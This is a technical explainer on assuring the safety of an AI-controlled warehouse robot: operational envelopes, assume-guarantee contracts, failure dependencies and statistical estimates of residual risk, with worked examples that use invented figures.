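|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | Keeps its speed | Collision |
| A person | A person | Slows but keeps going | Less severe collision |
| A person | A person | Steers around with enough room | Safe |
| A person | A person | Stops and waits | May block the aisle |
| A person | Nothing | Keeps its speed | Collision |
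| Nothing | Nothing | Keeps its speed | Safe |

The robot may also detect a person who isn't there. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that stops for a non-existent cyclist and risks being hit from behind. If the robot stops in the aisle for the same reason, someone pushing a trolley behind it could run into it.

A hazardous scenario combines the robot's activity, the state of the surroundings and the robot's decision. An example for the aisle is "The robot is carrying a tote, a person is in its path, and the robot keeps its speed." The scenario leaves out whether the robot has detected the person, because that is only a possible cause. Site details help engineers judge severity. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make it worse by making braking less effective.

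The method covers hazards that come from autonomy, so the operator still needs an ordinary machinery assessment for trapped fingers or a falling rack. The method also can't guarantee that its list is complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing every driving situation as impossible. One aisle is far simpler than a city, but the operator should still ask experienced staff to review the list and compare it with the robot's operating records.

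### An envelope for the aisle

The operator could now write the envelope as follows. The numbers are invented, and real ones would have to come from tests.

| Limits | Inside the envelope | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Aisle 7 only, with at least 2.5 metres of clear width; dry, level concrete; at least 150 lux | Floor markings, an inspection before each shift, a light sensor |
| Operational | Only staff who have completed the robot training; no more than 40 crossings a day on average in any week; no forklifts; network working | Badge reader, people counter, robot log |
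| Model-related | Moving closed, opaque grey totes of up to 12 kilograms, using the approved prompts; no more than 0.5 metres per second with over 8 kilograms | Tote labels, weight sensor, robot log |

The last column matters because the robot and the staff can't respond to a limit that nobody is checking. Some checks have to be indirect. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses the fast setting of its automatic windscreen wipers as a sign of heavy rain. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the car's limit.

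Measurements are imprecise, so the limits also need a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of 20, might use a limit of 12. The aisle's limit of 150 lux would be sensible if tests showed that the robot worked well in light as low as 100.

### Three borderline cases

An auditor walks down the aisle with the shift manager. The auditor hasn't done the training, so the situation is outside the envelope, even though the scanner should detect the auditor's legs as well as anyone else's. The risk may be hardly any higher, but the evidence covers only people who know how the robot moves. The envelope as written doesn't allow escorted visits, though the manager might think an escort makes the visit acceptable. The operator could park the robot during visits, or test escorted visits and add them to the envelope.

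The warehouse then buys some transparent totes. The envelope clearly excludes them because it specifies "opaque grey", whereas two people could easily disagree about whether "standard totes" included them. Laboratory tests for the York robot also support the restriction, since Osborne and Hawkins found that no single sensor could detect a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container in every kind of lighting. The aisle robot might fail to find a clear tote on a shelf, which would mostly waste time, or fail to notice one on the floor and push it into someone's ankles. The operator should test for both failures before changing the list.

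On another day, someone leaves a pallet in the aisle for 20 minutes. The robot's map still shows it in aisle 7, but only 1.8 metres of clear width remain. The robot is therefore outside the envelope. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar problem for a car that can drive itself only on motorways. An accident closes lanes and diverts traffic onto a minor road, and the car must detect that it is reaching its boundary.

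The robot then needs a safe response. Ando suggests restricted operation, a handover to a person, or a move to a minimum-risk condition. Driving around through aisle 8 would take the robot further outside its envelope, and stopping beside the pallet could block the remaining gap. The operator might instead have it back up slowly to a marked bay and wait, if tests have covered this. Ando's proposed test programme includes blocked routes for such reasons.

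### How wide to make the envelope

A narrow envelope needs less evidence. With one type of tote, one floor condition, two light levels and two levels of crowding, there are 4 combinations to test. With six types of tote, three floor conditions, four light levels and five levels of crowding, there are 360. At 20 trials per combination, the total grows from 80 trials to 7,200. Engineers can leave out combinations they have good reason to think don't matter, but they have to justify each omission.

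The disadvantage of a narrow envelope is that the robot will leave it more often. Suppose 5% of the year's 10,000 crossings happen outside it, and the chance of a harmful contact per crossing is 1 in 10,000 inside and 1 in 1,000 outside. The expected number of harmful contacts is 9,500/10,000 + 500/1,000 = 1.45 a year. The claim about risk inside the envelope would be correct, but people in the aisle would face 45% more harmful contacts than if the robot had always stayed inside.

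Stopping the robot at the boundary avoids most of that extra risk, but frequent handovers create other risks. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that navigates itself in wide channels and hands control to its crew whenever the channel narrows. People may not be ready to take over, and they get worse at tasks they rarely practise. Drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car.

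A robot can also switch back and forth when conditions hover around a limit, such as when passing clouds keep changing the light. Osborne and Hawkins recommend separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The aisle robot might stop below 150 lux and restart only once the light has stayed above 180 lux for a minute.

As a compromise, a system can keep operating under a smaller set of conditions when something has changed or failed. Hawkins and colleagues call this a reduced operating domain. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could continue at low speed to a safe place. The aisle robot could work at half speed on a damp floor, but the operator would need evidence for that mode too.

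The best width for the envelope will probably become clear only with use. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development and testing, planned its OpenODD format partly so that engineers could measure how often conditions occur and track how an ODD tightens or expands. The warehouse operator could start with a narrow envelope and log why the robot leaves it. If rain from the loading door causes 45 of the first 60 exits, the operator could test the brakes on wet concrete and widen the envelope, or put down a mat.

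## Naming and testing the assumptions

If the operator puts a mat by the loading door, the claim about the aisle will depend on the mat keeping the concrete dry. The claim already depends on working brakes and on the scanner having a clear view of anyone who crosses. Every deployment claim relies on assumptions like these, because nobody can prove in advance how people, floors and equipment will behave.

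An assumption differs from a description of the site. *GSN and SACM*, a guide to Goal Structuring Notation from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, treats an assumption as a claim that the writer marks as assumed, whereas "context" can simply describe the setting. Under OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a common format for assurance cases, the writer declares an assumption without supporting evidence or argument.

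Unlike the description "Aisle 7 has racks on both sides", the statement "The scanner can see everyone who crosses" is an assumption, and a badly parked pallet could make it false within hours. A limit in the site envelope can also come with an unstated assumption. The operator chose the minimum clear width of 2.5 metres, so that number can't turn out to be false, but the operator also assumes that the robot will stop when less than 2.5 metres remains.

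The operator should have a reason to believe each assumption. If that reason grows into a full argument backed by tests, the assumption becomes a supported claim.

### If the surroundings meet A, the system delivers G

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to state such conditions exactly. Engineers write a contract with two parts: if the surroundings meet A, the system delivers G. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies such contracts to AI agents, and describes A as what the surroundings must supply and G as what the agent must then do. For the aisle robot, a contract might be:

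- **A:** the scanner has a clear view of the person, the floor is dry, and the load is no more than 12 kilograms.
- **G:** the robot stops before it touches anyone who walks into its path.

G should cover someone walking into the robot's path, because the robot has to respond to ordinary events like this. A supplier could instead write into A that nobody ever steps in front of the robot. G would then be easy to meet, but the contract would be useless in an aisle that people cross 40 times a day. The paper calls a contract compatible if at least one possible environment satisfies A, so this contract would pass because an empty aisle satisfies A. The operator therefore has to compare A with the actual aisle.

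The contract guarantees nothing while A is false. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can drive through a crowded hospital corridor, although hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. If the robot drives there during those hours, every guarantee that depends on it staying within its permitted domain becomes invalid. It might still get through without touching anyone, but nobody has justified a claim that it will.

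Even a mathematical proof of safety needs assumptions, because a proof relates a system to a model of it and never relates the model to the world, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the missing step as:

> (m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In the aisle example, m could be a calculation of the robot's stopping distance, x the brake tests that support it, w the real robot, and e the aisle on a given day. The letter u stands for all four together. If the guarantee holds in the calculation (Ĝ) and the assumptions connecting the calculation to the aisle are true, the guarantee holds in the aisle (G).

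Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on computer-controlled machines. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27%, but only 8.5% of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned sensing or perception. They conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. The survey leaves out research on how people interact with machines, and it covers only academic papers, so suppliers' own safety files may be better or worse. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also consider assumptions about the environment among the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering a critical system.

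### How suppliers pass on assumptions

Component suppliers often have to make assumptions about a machine that doesn't exist yet. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, includes a formal procedure for this. A supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a component such as a chip or a piece of software designed without a particular vehicle in mind. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier replaces the missing information about the vehicle with justified assumptions and derives the component's safety requirements from them.

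The company that builds the component into a vehicle then has to check those assumptions. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every "assumption of use". The *Safety Management Guideline*, from the automotive software project Eclipse S-CORE, requires engineers to validate the assumptions when they integrate the component into its target application.

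Suppose a chip supplier assumes that a car can tolerate a steering fault for 100 milliseconds and designs the chip to react in 80. If the fault becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds in one car, the chip can work as specified and still react too late. The integrator would need a faster chip, or a car that can tolerate the fault for longer.

Combining components creates more assumptions to name and test. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes HCC Embedded, which sells network software as separate modules, each developed out of context. Choosing a set of modules leads to a new set of tests that match the new requirements and assumptions.

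Machinery suppliers pass on assumptions too. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) warns that the scanner can't monitor areas in the shadow of an obstacle. SICK tells the installation's designer to keep obstacles out of the field of view, check whether any unavoidable shadows pose a risk, and add other protection if necessary. Smoke, condensation, strong reflections and direct sunlight can also interfere with the scanner.

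In the warehouse, the assumption that the scanner has a clear view might pass from the scanner maker to the robot manufacturer, then to the integrator and then to the operator. At each step, someone either makes it true or passes it on. The robot manufacturer can position the scanner so that the robot's own body doesn't block it, but can't keep pallets out of aisle 7. The operator can keep them out, but may never have seen the scanner's manual because it bought the scanner as part of the robot.

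Assumptions about other systems at the site also need to be named and tested. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests arguing that system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration. For example, the aisle robot might be safe if the warehouse software never sends a forklift down the same aisle.

### How much a failed assumption adds to the risk

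The operator can divide the risk according to whether an assumption holds:

> P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

Let A mean that the scanner has a clear view of the person crossing. Suppose something blocks the view in 1% of crossings, and the chance of a harmful contact is one in a million per crossing when the view is clear and one in a hundred when it is blocked. These figures are invented.

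| Scanner's view | Crossings a year | Chance of harm per crossing | Expected harmful contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099 |
| Blocked | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| All crossings | 10,000 | about 1.01 in 10,000 | about 1.01 |

The operator should expect about one harmful contact a year, and 99% of that risk comes from the 100 crossings with a blocked view. If the view were always clear, the rate would be one harmful contact every hundred years.

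The division also helps the operator decide what to fix. Making the scanner ten times safer when its view is clear would reduce expected contacts from 1.01 a year to 1.00, while halving the number of blocked crossings would reduce them to 0.51. To bring the expected rate down to one contact in ten years, the operator would have to limit blocked crossings to about nine a year.

The 1% has to be a share of crossings, which may differ from the share of working hours. If pallets stand in the way for 1% of the day, mostly while staff are unloading a lorry, 5% of crossings might happen while the pallets are there. The operator should then expect about five contacts a year.

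Testing the assumption means finding out how often it fails and what happens when it does. An overhead camera could record how often something blocks the scanner's view of a person. To see what happens when the view is blocked, the operator could place a pallet in the aisle and move a dummy out from behind it as the robot approaches. An ordinary trial of 1,000 crossings would include only about ten with a blocked view, so it would reveal little about the situation that causes nearly all the harm.

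The same multiplication can help the operator rank the other assumptions. If the lights fail during 10 crossings a year, and the chance of contact in the dark is 1 in 10,000 per crossing, these failures add only 0.001 contacts a year. The operator should deal with the pallets first.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both miss the same person only if their failures are independent. In that case, two safeguards that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss the same person once in a million crossings.

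In Stanford Law School's example, the robot's action model and its safety layer share a camera view that a pallet blocks. Suppose this happens in 1 of every 1,000 crossings. Each layer misses the person 90% of the time when the pallet is in the way, and 1 time in 10,000 when it isn't. Either layer alone would miss about one person in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same person is:

> 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00081

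That is about 1 in 1,200, so the second layer adds very little protection. This is about 800 times worse than one in a million, even though the calculation assumes that the two layers' errors are independent given whether a pallet is there.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers cannot feasibly confirm that failures are fully independent. They also see little reason to expect it, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. But they accept that combinations of different systems are generally more reliable than single ones, and that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence. The operator can therefore count a second safeguard as some protection, but shouldn't simply multiply the two failure rates.

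Stanford Law School suggests additional sensors, cautious behaviour when something blocks the view, or physical restrictions on the workspace. An additional sensor may need a different position as well as a different technology. The aisle robot's cameras and laser scanner are all on the robot, so one pallet can block them all. A ceiling camera could see over the pallet, but if it sends its pictures over the wireless network, the claim also depends on that network.

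A low speed limit at blind corners would help even if the sensors failed to detect a person. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer to base the strongest assurance on a simple backup that uses no AI. Their example is a conventional navigation system that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace.

### Silent failures

When a scanner detects a fault in itself, the robot can stop and report it. In a silent failure, the robot keeps acting confidently on a false picture of its surroundings. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines a silent failure as a control system authorising an action that the true situation would rule out, or authorising one without sufficient evidence. The definition includes cases where nobody gets hurt, such as a robot taking a blind corner at full speed when the corner happens to be empty.

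Or lists several causes, including sensors that drift, objects that hide other objects, and conditions unlike the training data. A model may also wrongly conclude that it can use a path, tool or surface. Or illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot and a formula for how much room it needs to stop:

> d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the robot's speed, τ is the delay before it starts braking, a is its deceleration and m is a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres of clear floor. If it can confirm only 0.8 metres, it should slow down or stop. At 0.5 metres per second it would need only about 0.4 metres.

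The failure happens when an outdated map or a hidden pallet makes the aisle look clearer than it is. The AI model proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions accepts "move to the target pallet" because the request is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as correct. Each part works as intended, but none checks whether the information about the aisle is reliable.

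*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver threw the pedestrian under a driverless taxi. The taxi misclassified the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging the pedestrian across the street. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included that event.

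A system that checks an assumption can fail silently too. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras, and Tesla added a function to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the function failed to detect common visibility problems or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

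These findings are not final, because NHTSA has moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis. They also can't show how often the function fails, because the investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles and NHTSA suspects that some crashes went unreported. But the timing problem would apply equally in the aisle, where an alarm that sounds when the robot is half a metre from someone is too late at 1.2 metres per second.

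### A record for each assumption

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests asking which assumptions people accept, who takes responsibility for them, and what happens if they fail. At a physical site, the operator also needs a reason to believe each assumption and a way to detect its failure. Two entries for the aisle might look like this, again with invented figures:

| | Clear view | Braking |
|---|---|---|
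| Statement | Something blocks the scanner's view of a person in no more than 9 crossings a year | With a 12-kilogram tote, the robot stops within 0.4 metres from 0.5 metres per second |
| Reason for believing it | Overhead video from after the operator banned pallets from the aisle | Brake tests on the aisle floor, with new and worn tyres |
| Who keeps it true | The shift manager | The maintenance contractor |
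| How its failure is detected | The robot compares each scan with a stored outline of the empty aisle | The robot logs every stopping distance |
| What happens then | The robot stops and calls the shift manager | The robot parks until someone repairs it |

Each assumption has to be stated precisely enough that an observation could contradict it. Li and colleagues left out assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which fail this test. They give a better example from a paper on sensor dropouts, which assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The operator could check a rule like that against the robot's log.

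The person who keeps an assumption true does not have to own the remaining risk. The shift manager, for example, can keep the aisle clear without accepting that risk.

The detection method must work early enough, and it shouldn't depend on the thing it is checking. A laser scanner may be unable to distinguish a pallet from other solid objects, so the robot in the table compares the scan with a stored outline. If the robot detected 90 of the original 100 blocked crossings in time and stopped without causing harm, expected harmful contacts would fall from 1.01 to 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years.

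Some failures, such as an unknown gap in the model's training, may have no practical detector. The operator can then use a pessimistic figure for how often the assumption fails, or add protection that doesn't depend on the assumption.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

The list of assumptions may never be complete, and the dangerous assumption may be one nobody wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby say that difficult cases for perception do not seem to "thin out" as engineers consider more of them, so doubling the length of the list might not halve the remaining risk.

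The operator can cover more causes of a problem by stating the assumption in terms of the effect. "The scanner has a clear view" covers obstruction by pallets, condensation, a jacket hung over the scanner, and causes nobody has thought of. A list of forbidden objects would miss some of these.

Some protections work whatever has gone wrong. Suppose a lower speed and padding on the arms reduce the chance of harm in a blocked crossing from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Expected contacts would again fall to about 0.11 a year, and the padding would also help if someone got too close for a reason not on the list. The operator should still say that the risk estimate leaves out unknown failures, or add an explicit allowance for them. An assumption that someone discovers later is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim.

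Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring warning signs, called safety performance indicators, while the system is in use. Their example is a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or the safety argument may be wrong. The operator could similarly count how often the robot passes within half a metre of someone without slowing down. If this happens five times in a week, something the claim relies on is probably false, even if every listed assumption still appears to hold.

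## Estimating and stating the residual risk

Once the operator has recorded the assumptions, someone has to estimate how often and how badly the robot will hurt people while those assumptions hold. Few sites have enough injuries to base the estimate on, so it has to come from other things that people can count or measure.

### From a hazard to a number

ISO 12100 estimates risk from severity and three probability inputs, as Fabrico's *Machinery Risk Assessment* summarises it. The three inputs are how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid the harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the life-cycle survey by Yang and colleagues, combines them in a formula:

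> R = f × p × (1 − a) × L

Here f is the exposure, p is the chance of a hazardous event during each exposure, a is the chance that the person avoids harm, and L is the severity. If f is the number of exposures a year, the first three terms give the expected number of injuries a year.

Suppose the robot's gripper can trap a hand against a shelf. Pickers sometimes reach past the gripper, and a maintenance technician works on it with the scanner switched off. With invented figures, the calculation is:

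| People exposed | Exposures a year | Chance of unexpected movement | Chance of pulling away in time | Expected injuries a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pickers | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 1 technician | 20 | 1 in 500 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The technician's risk is 60 times a picker's. Averaged over all 31 people, the risk would be about 0.001 injuries per person per year, a twentieth of what the technician faces. The operator should therefore state the risk separately for each group. It should also give a separate figure for each hazard, because a total of "0.5 injuries a year" could mean bruised shins or crushed hands.

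Many risk assessments use ranks from 1 to 5 instead of measured values. Yang and colleagues warn that multiplying such ranks does not produce a probability. An event ranked 4 may be a hundred times as likely as one ranked 2, not twice as likely.

### Reducing the risk first

The operator should estimate the residual risk only after reducing the risk as far as is reasonable. Keyence's *3-step Method* sets out the order that ISO 12100 gives to designers. Each step mainly affects different terms in the formula:

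| Step | Examples in the aisle | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inherently safe design | A lower top speed, a rounded gripper, a walking route that avoids the aisle | Severity and exposure |
| 2. Safeguards and complementary measures | The laser scanner, a guard over the gripper, an emergency stop button | Chance of a hazardous event |
| 3. Information for use | Warning lights, signs, the manual | Chance of avoiding harm |

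The order matters because slowing a robot down reduces risk even when nobody reads the warning sign. According to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, the third step is for risk that the designer could not adequately reduce in other ways. So a supplier shouldn't offer a training video in place of a scanner.

Keyence also distinguishes the designer's measures from the user's, so there are two residual risks. The manufacturer can describe the risk that remains after its own measures, but a deployment claim must state the risk that remains after the operator has also trained the staff and banned pallets. If the manufacturer's estimate already assumes trained staff, the operator can't count the benefit of training again.

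A measure at one step can make another step easier. For example, a slower robot needs a smaller protected zone. Yang and colleagues give the distance that a robot must keep from a person:

> S = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed, T is its reaction time, a is its deceleration, and C allows for outstretched limbs and measurement errors. In the survey's example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.33 metres, the robot needs 1.9 metres of separation. At half that speed, the robot would need about 1.2 metres.

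Neither distance is enough if someone steps out from behind a rack one metre away. The operator then has to consider how hard the robot would hit them.

### Limiting the force of a contact

Contact limits set the maximum force and pressure that a machine may apply to each part of the body. They cover transient contact, such as a brief knock, and quasi-static contact, in which the machine presses part of the body against something. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier technical specification on collaborative robots. According to ISO, that edition includes an advisory annex on contact limits and another on validating applications that rely on them.

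For a brief knock, Yang and colleagues estimate the force as:

> F = v√(kμ), where μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person meet, k is the stiffness of the body part contacted, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the person and the robot. Suppose these masses are 75 and 150 kilograms, and the stiffness is 20,000 newtons per metre. Then μ is 50 kilograms and √(kμ) is 1,000, so a contact at 0.5 metres per second produces 500 newtons. If the limit were 250 newtons, the robot would have to slow to 0.25 metres per second.

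Speed has the largest effect here. Doubling the robot's speed would double the force, while doubling its mass would raise the force by only about 10%. Padding that halved the stiffness would reduce the force by 29%. Pressure is force divided by area, so a sharp corner could exceed the pressure limit even at an acceptable force.

If the robot can't exceed a force limit, even frequent contacts should stay within it, so the limit is useful without an estimate of how often contacts happen. But the formula is simplified and doesn't replace measurements on the real machine. It also assumes the person can move away after the knock. With racks on both sides of the aisle, the robot could pin someone while its motors keep pushing. A light push could also make someone fall and hit their head on a rack, an injury that a contact limit would not cover.

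Some machines far exceed such limits. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoid robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

### What a trial without accidents shows

Suppose the operator runs the robot for 60 days, with 40 crossings a day, and it never touches anyone. If each crossing carries the same independent chance p of a harmful contact, the chance of n clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

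> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the pilot, n is 2,400, so the bound is 3/2,400 = 0.00125 per crossing. At 10,000 crossings a year, the bound is 12.5 harmful contacts a year.

The bound means that a robot causing 12.5 contacts a year would have a 5% chance of finishing the pilot with none. It isn't a forecast, and the true number might be close to zero. The clean record is good evidence that the robot doesn't hit somebody every week, but it can't distinguish one contact a year from one in a century.

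To support a claim of one contact in ten years, the operator would need a bound of 1 in 100,000 per crossing. That takes 300,000 crossings without a contact, or 30 years of piloting. A robot that just met the target would probably fail this test, because it would average three contacts in 300,000 crossings. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot would have to average only about one contact in 285 years.

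Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by the research organisation RAND. By RAND's method, a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver.

The crossings in a pilot are rarely independent. A pallet may block the same corner all afternoon, or the same five people may do most of the crossing. Yang and colleagues use a standard correction for trials that come in groups:

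> n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results). If crossings on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,400 crossings contain as much information as 490 independent ones, and the bound rises from 12.5 contacts a year to about 61. With a correlation of 1, the pilot would count as 60 independent crossings.

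The operator can't estimate ρ from a pilot in which every result was the same. A log of near misses might help, since several on one day and none for a fortnight would suggest a strong correlation. More days would then be more useful than more crossings per day. If the robot will also work through a wet winter, correcting for correlation can't make up for running the pilot in a dry summer.

### When someone stops the robot

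Pilots often have a supervisor who stops the robot if it seems about to hit somebody. If the supervisor does so, nobody finds out what the robot would have done. Yang and colleagues suggest counting these cases separately. If k of n crossings end in a known contact and m end with an intervention whose outcome is unclear, the share of crossings that would have ended in contact lies in this range:

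> from k/n to (k + m)/n

In the survey's example, 12 of 500 trials end in an intervention and none in a known accident, so the range is 0 to 2.4%. This range covers only those 500 trials. To allow for chance, the operator could count all 12 interventions as accidents and calculate a 95% upper bound, which is about 3.9%.

If the supervisor in the aisle stopped the robot in 6 of the 2,400 crossings, the same cautious approach would give a bound of about 49 contacts a year instead of 12.5. This correction applies if the robot will later work alone. If the supervisor will stay, the interventions are part of the system, but the claim must include the condition that a trained supervisor is always watching.

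The operator may be able to reduce the uncertainty by reconstructing each case from the logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this for a monitor that can override a car's driving software. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked. The answer depends on the simulation, including how it predicts other people would have reacted.

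The log also needs enough detail to show how the monitor failed. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor can stop the car needlessly or let it continue into danger, and an assessor can't tell which happened if the log records only "failure". Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use it cautiously. An aisle log should therefore distinguish a needless stop, which wastes time, from a missed person.

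### Testing the safeguard separately

The operator can avoid a 30-year pilot by splitting the rare event into two more common ones. A "demand" is a crossing in which the robot keeps heading for a person and only the scanner can prevent a contact:

> P(contact) = P(demand) × P(the robot does not stop in time, given a demand)

Suppose overhead video from the pilot shows 24 demands in 2,400 crossings, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.4%. The video matters because the scanner's own log would leave out anyone whom the scanner never detected. Engineers then stage 6,000 demands with a dummy, and the robot stops in time every time. The bound on failure is 3/6,000, or 0.0005. The expected number of contacts is at most:

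> 10,000 × 0.014 × 0.0005 = 0.07 a year

That is about one contact in 14 years. The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%. At one test every two minutes, the staged stops would take 200 hours.

The method doesn't require the scanner and the AI model to fail independently, but the staged demands must resemble the real ones. If in 1 of every 100 real demands the scanner cannot see the person and the robot never stops in time, the true rate is one contact a year. Six thousand tests with a clear view would never reveal this, as the operator would expect from the blocked-scanner calculation. The tests must also vary the load, floor condition and tyre wear, because otherwise they mostly repeat the same trial.

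### Simulating rare situations

Simulation can cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but most of an ordinary simulation is spent on people crossing a clear aisle at a safe distance. Rare-event simulation, also called importance sampling, includes dangerous situations more often and then corrects for their higher frequency. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes three stages: finding the conditions in which failures are likely, targeting them, and calculating an upper bound on the failure rate.

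The method's details come from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. Each simulated crossing gets a weight w, which is its likelihood in normal operation divided by its likelihood in the simulation. The estimate Z is the total weight of the crossings that end in contact, divided by the number of simulations N. The upper bound is:

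> Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, β is the chance that the bound is wrong, and W is the largest possible weight. Engineers keep W small by drawing some of the simulated crossings from normal operation. This also helps them find failures in situations they thought were safe.

Suppose a person steps out within a metre of the robot in 1 of every 1,000 crossings, and the robot hits them in a tenth of these cases, so the true contact rate is 1 in 10,000 crossings. An ordinary simulation of 100,000 crossings would contain about ten contacts, and its estimate would typically be off by 32%. If half of the simulated crossings were drawn only from the dangerous cases, the simulation would contain about 5,000 contacts, each with a weight of about 1/500, and the typical error would fall to 1.4%.

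The guaranteed bound improves more slowly than the estimate. At 95% confidence, targeted simulation would give a bound of 2.8 in 10,000, compared with about 1.7 in 10,000 from ordinary simulation, because the last term in the formula is large. The two bounds would be about equal at a million simulations, and the targeted one would be lower beyond that. In Dietrich and colleagues' test of a car's cruise control, the bound from targeted simulation approached the true failure rate faster than the bound from ordinary simulation.

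For the calculation, the engineers also need to know how likely each situation is in normal operation. If people actually step out in 1 of every 200 crossings, the estimate is five times too low, however many simulations the engineers run. DNV also treats the result as valid only if the simulator is close enough to the real system, since a simulator with perfect brakes, for example, will never show a brake failure.

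### Using earlier evidence

The 3/n rule does not use what the operator knew before the pilot. Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief, called a prior, and updates it with new results. But assessors usually have to specify a complete prior, and when accidents are rare, arbitrary details of that prior can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for a goal ε, such as one failure in a million crossings, and for the confidence θ that the system already meets it. They also ask for the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. They then use the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. After n crossings without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is:

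> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This assumes that a robot that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a robot that misses the goal is only slightly worse than p, the case that is hardest to rule out from a clean record.

For cars, 90% prior confidence that they meet a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. For the aisle, suppose the operator is 90% confident beforehand that the rate is at most one contact in a hundred years. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is at most one contact in ten years would then take about 83,000 clean crossings, or a little over eight years. With 50% prior confidence, it would take 33 years.

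The 60-day pilot would raise the operator's confidence only from 90% to 90.2%. Almost all of that confidence would still come from the prior, so the prior needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. They also point to safety subsystems that use no machine learning, because engineers can check these by conventional methods.

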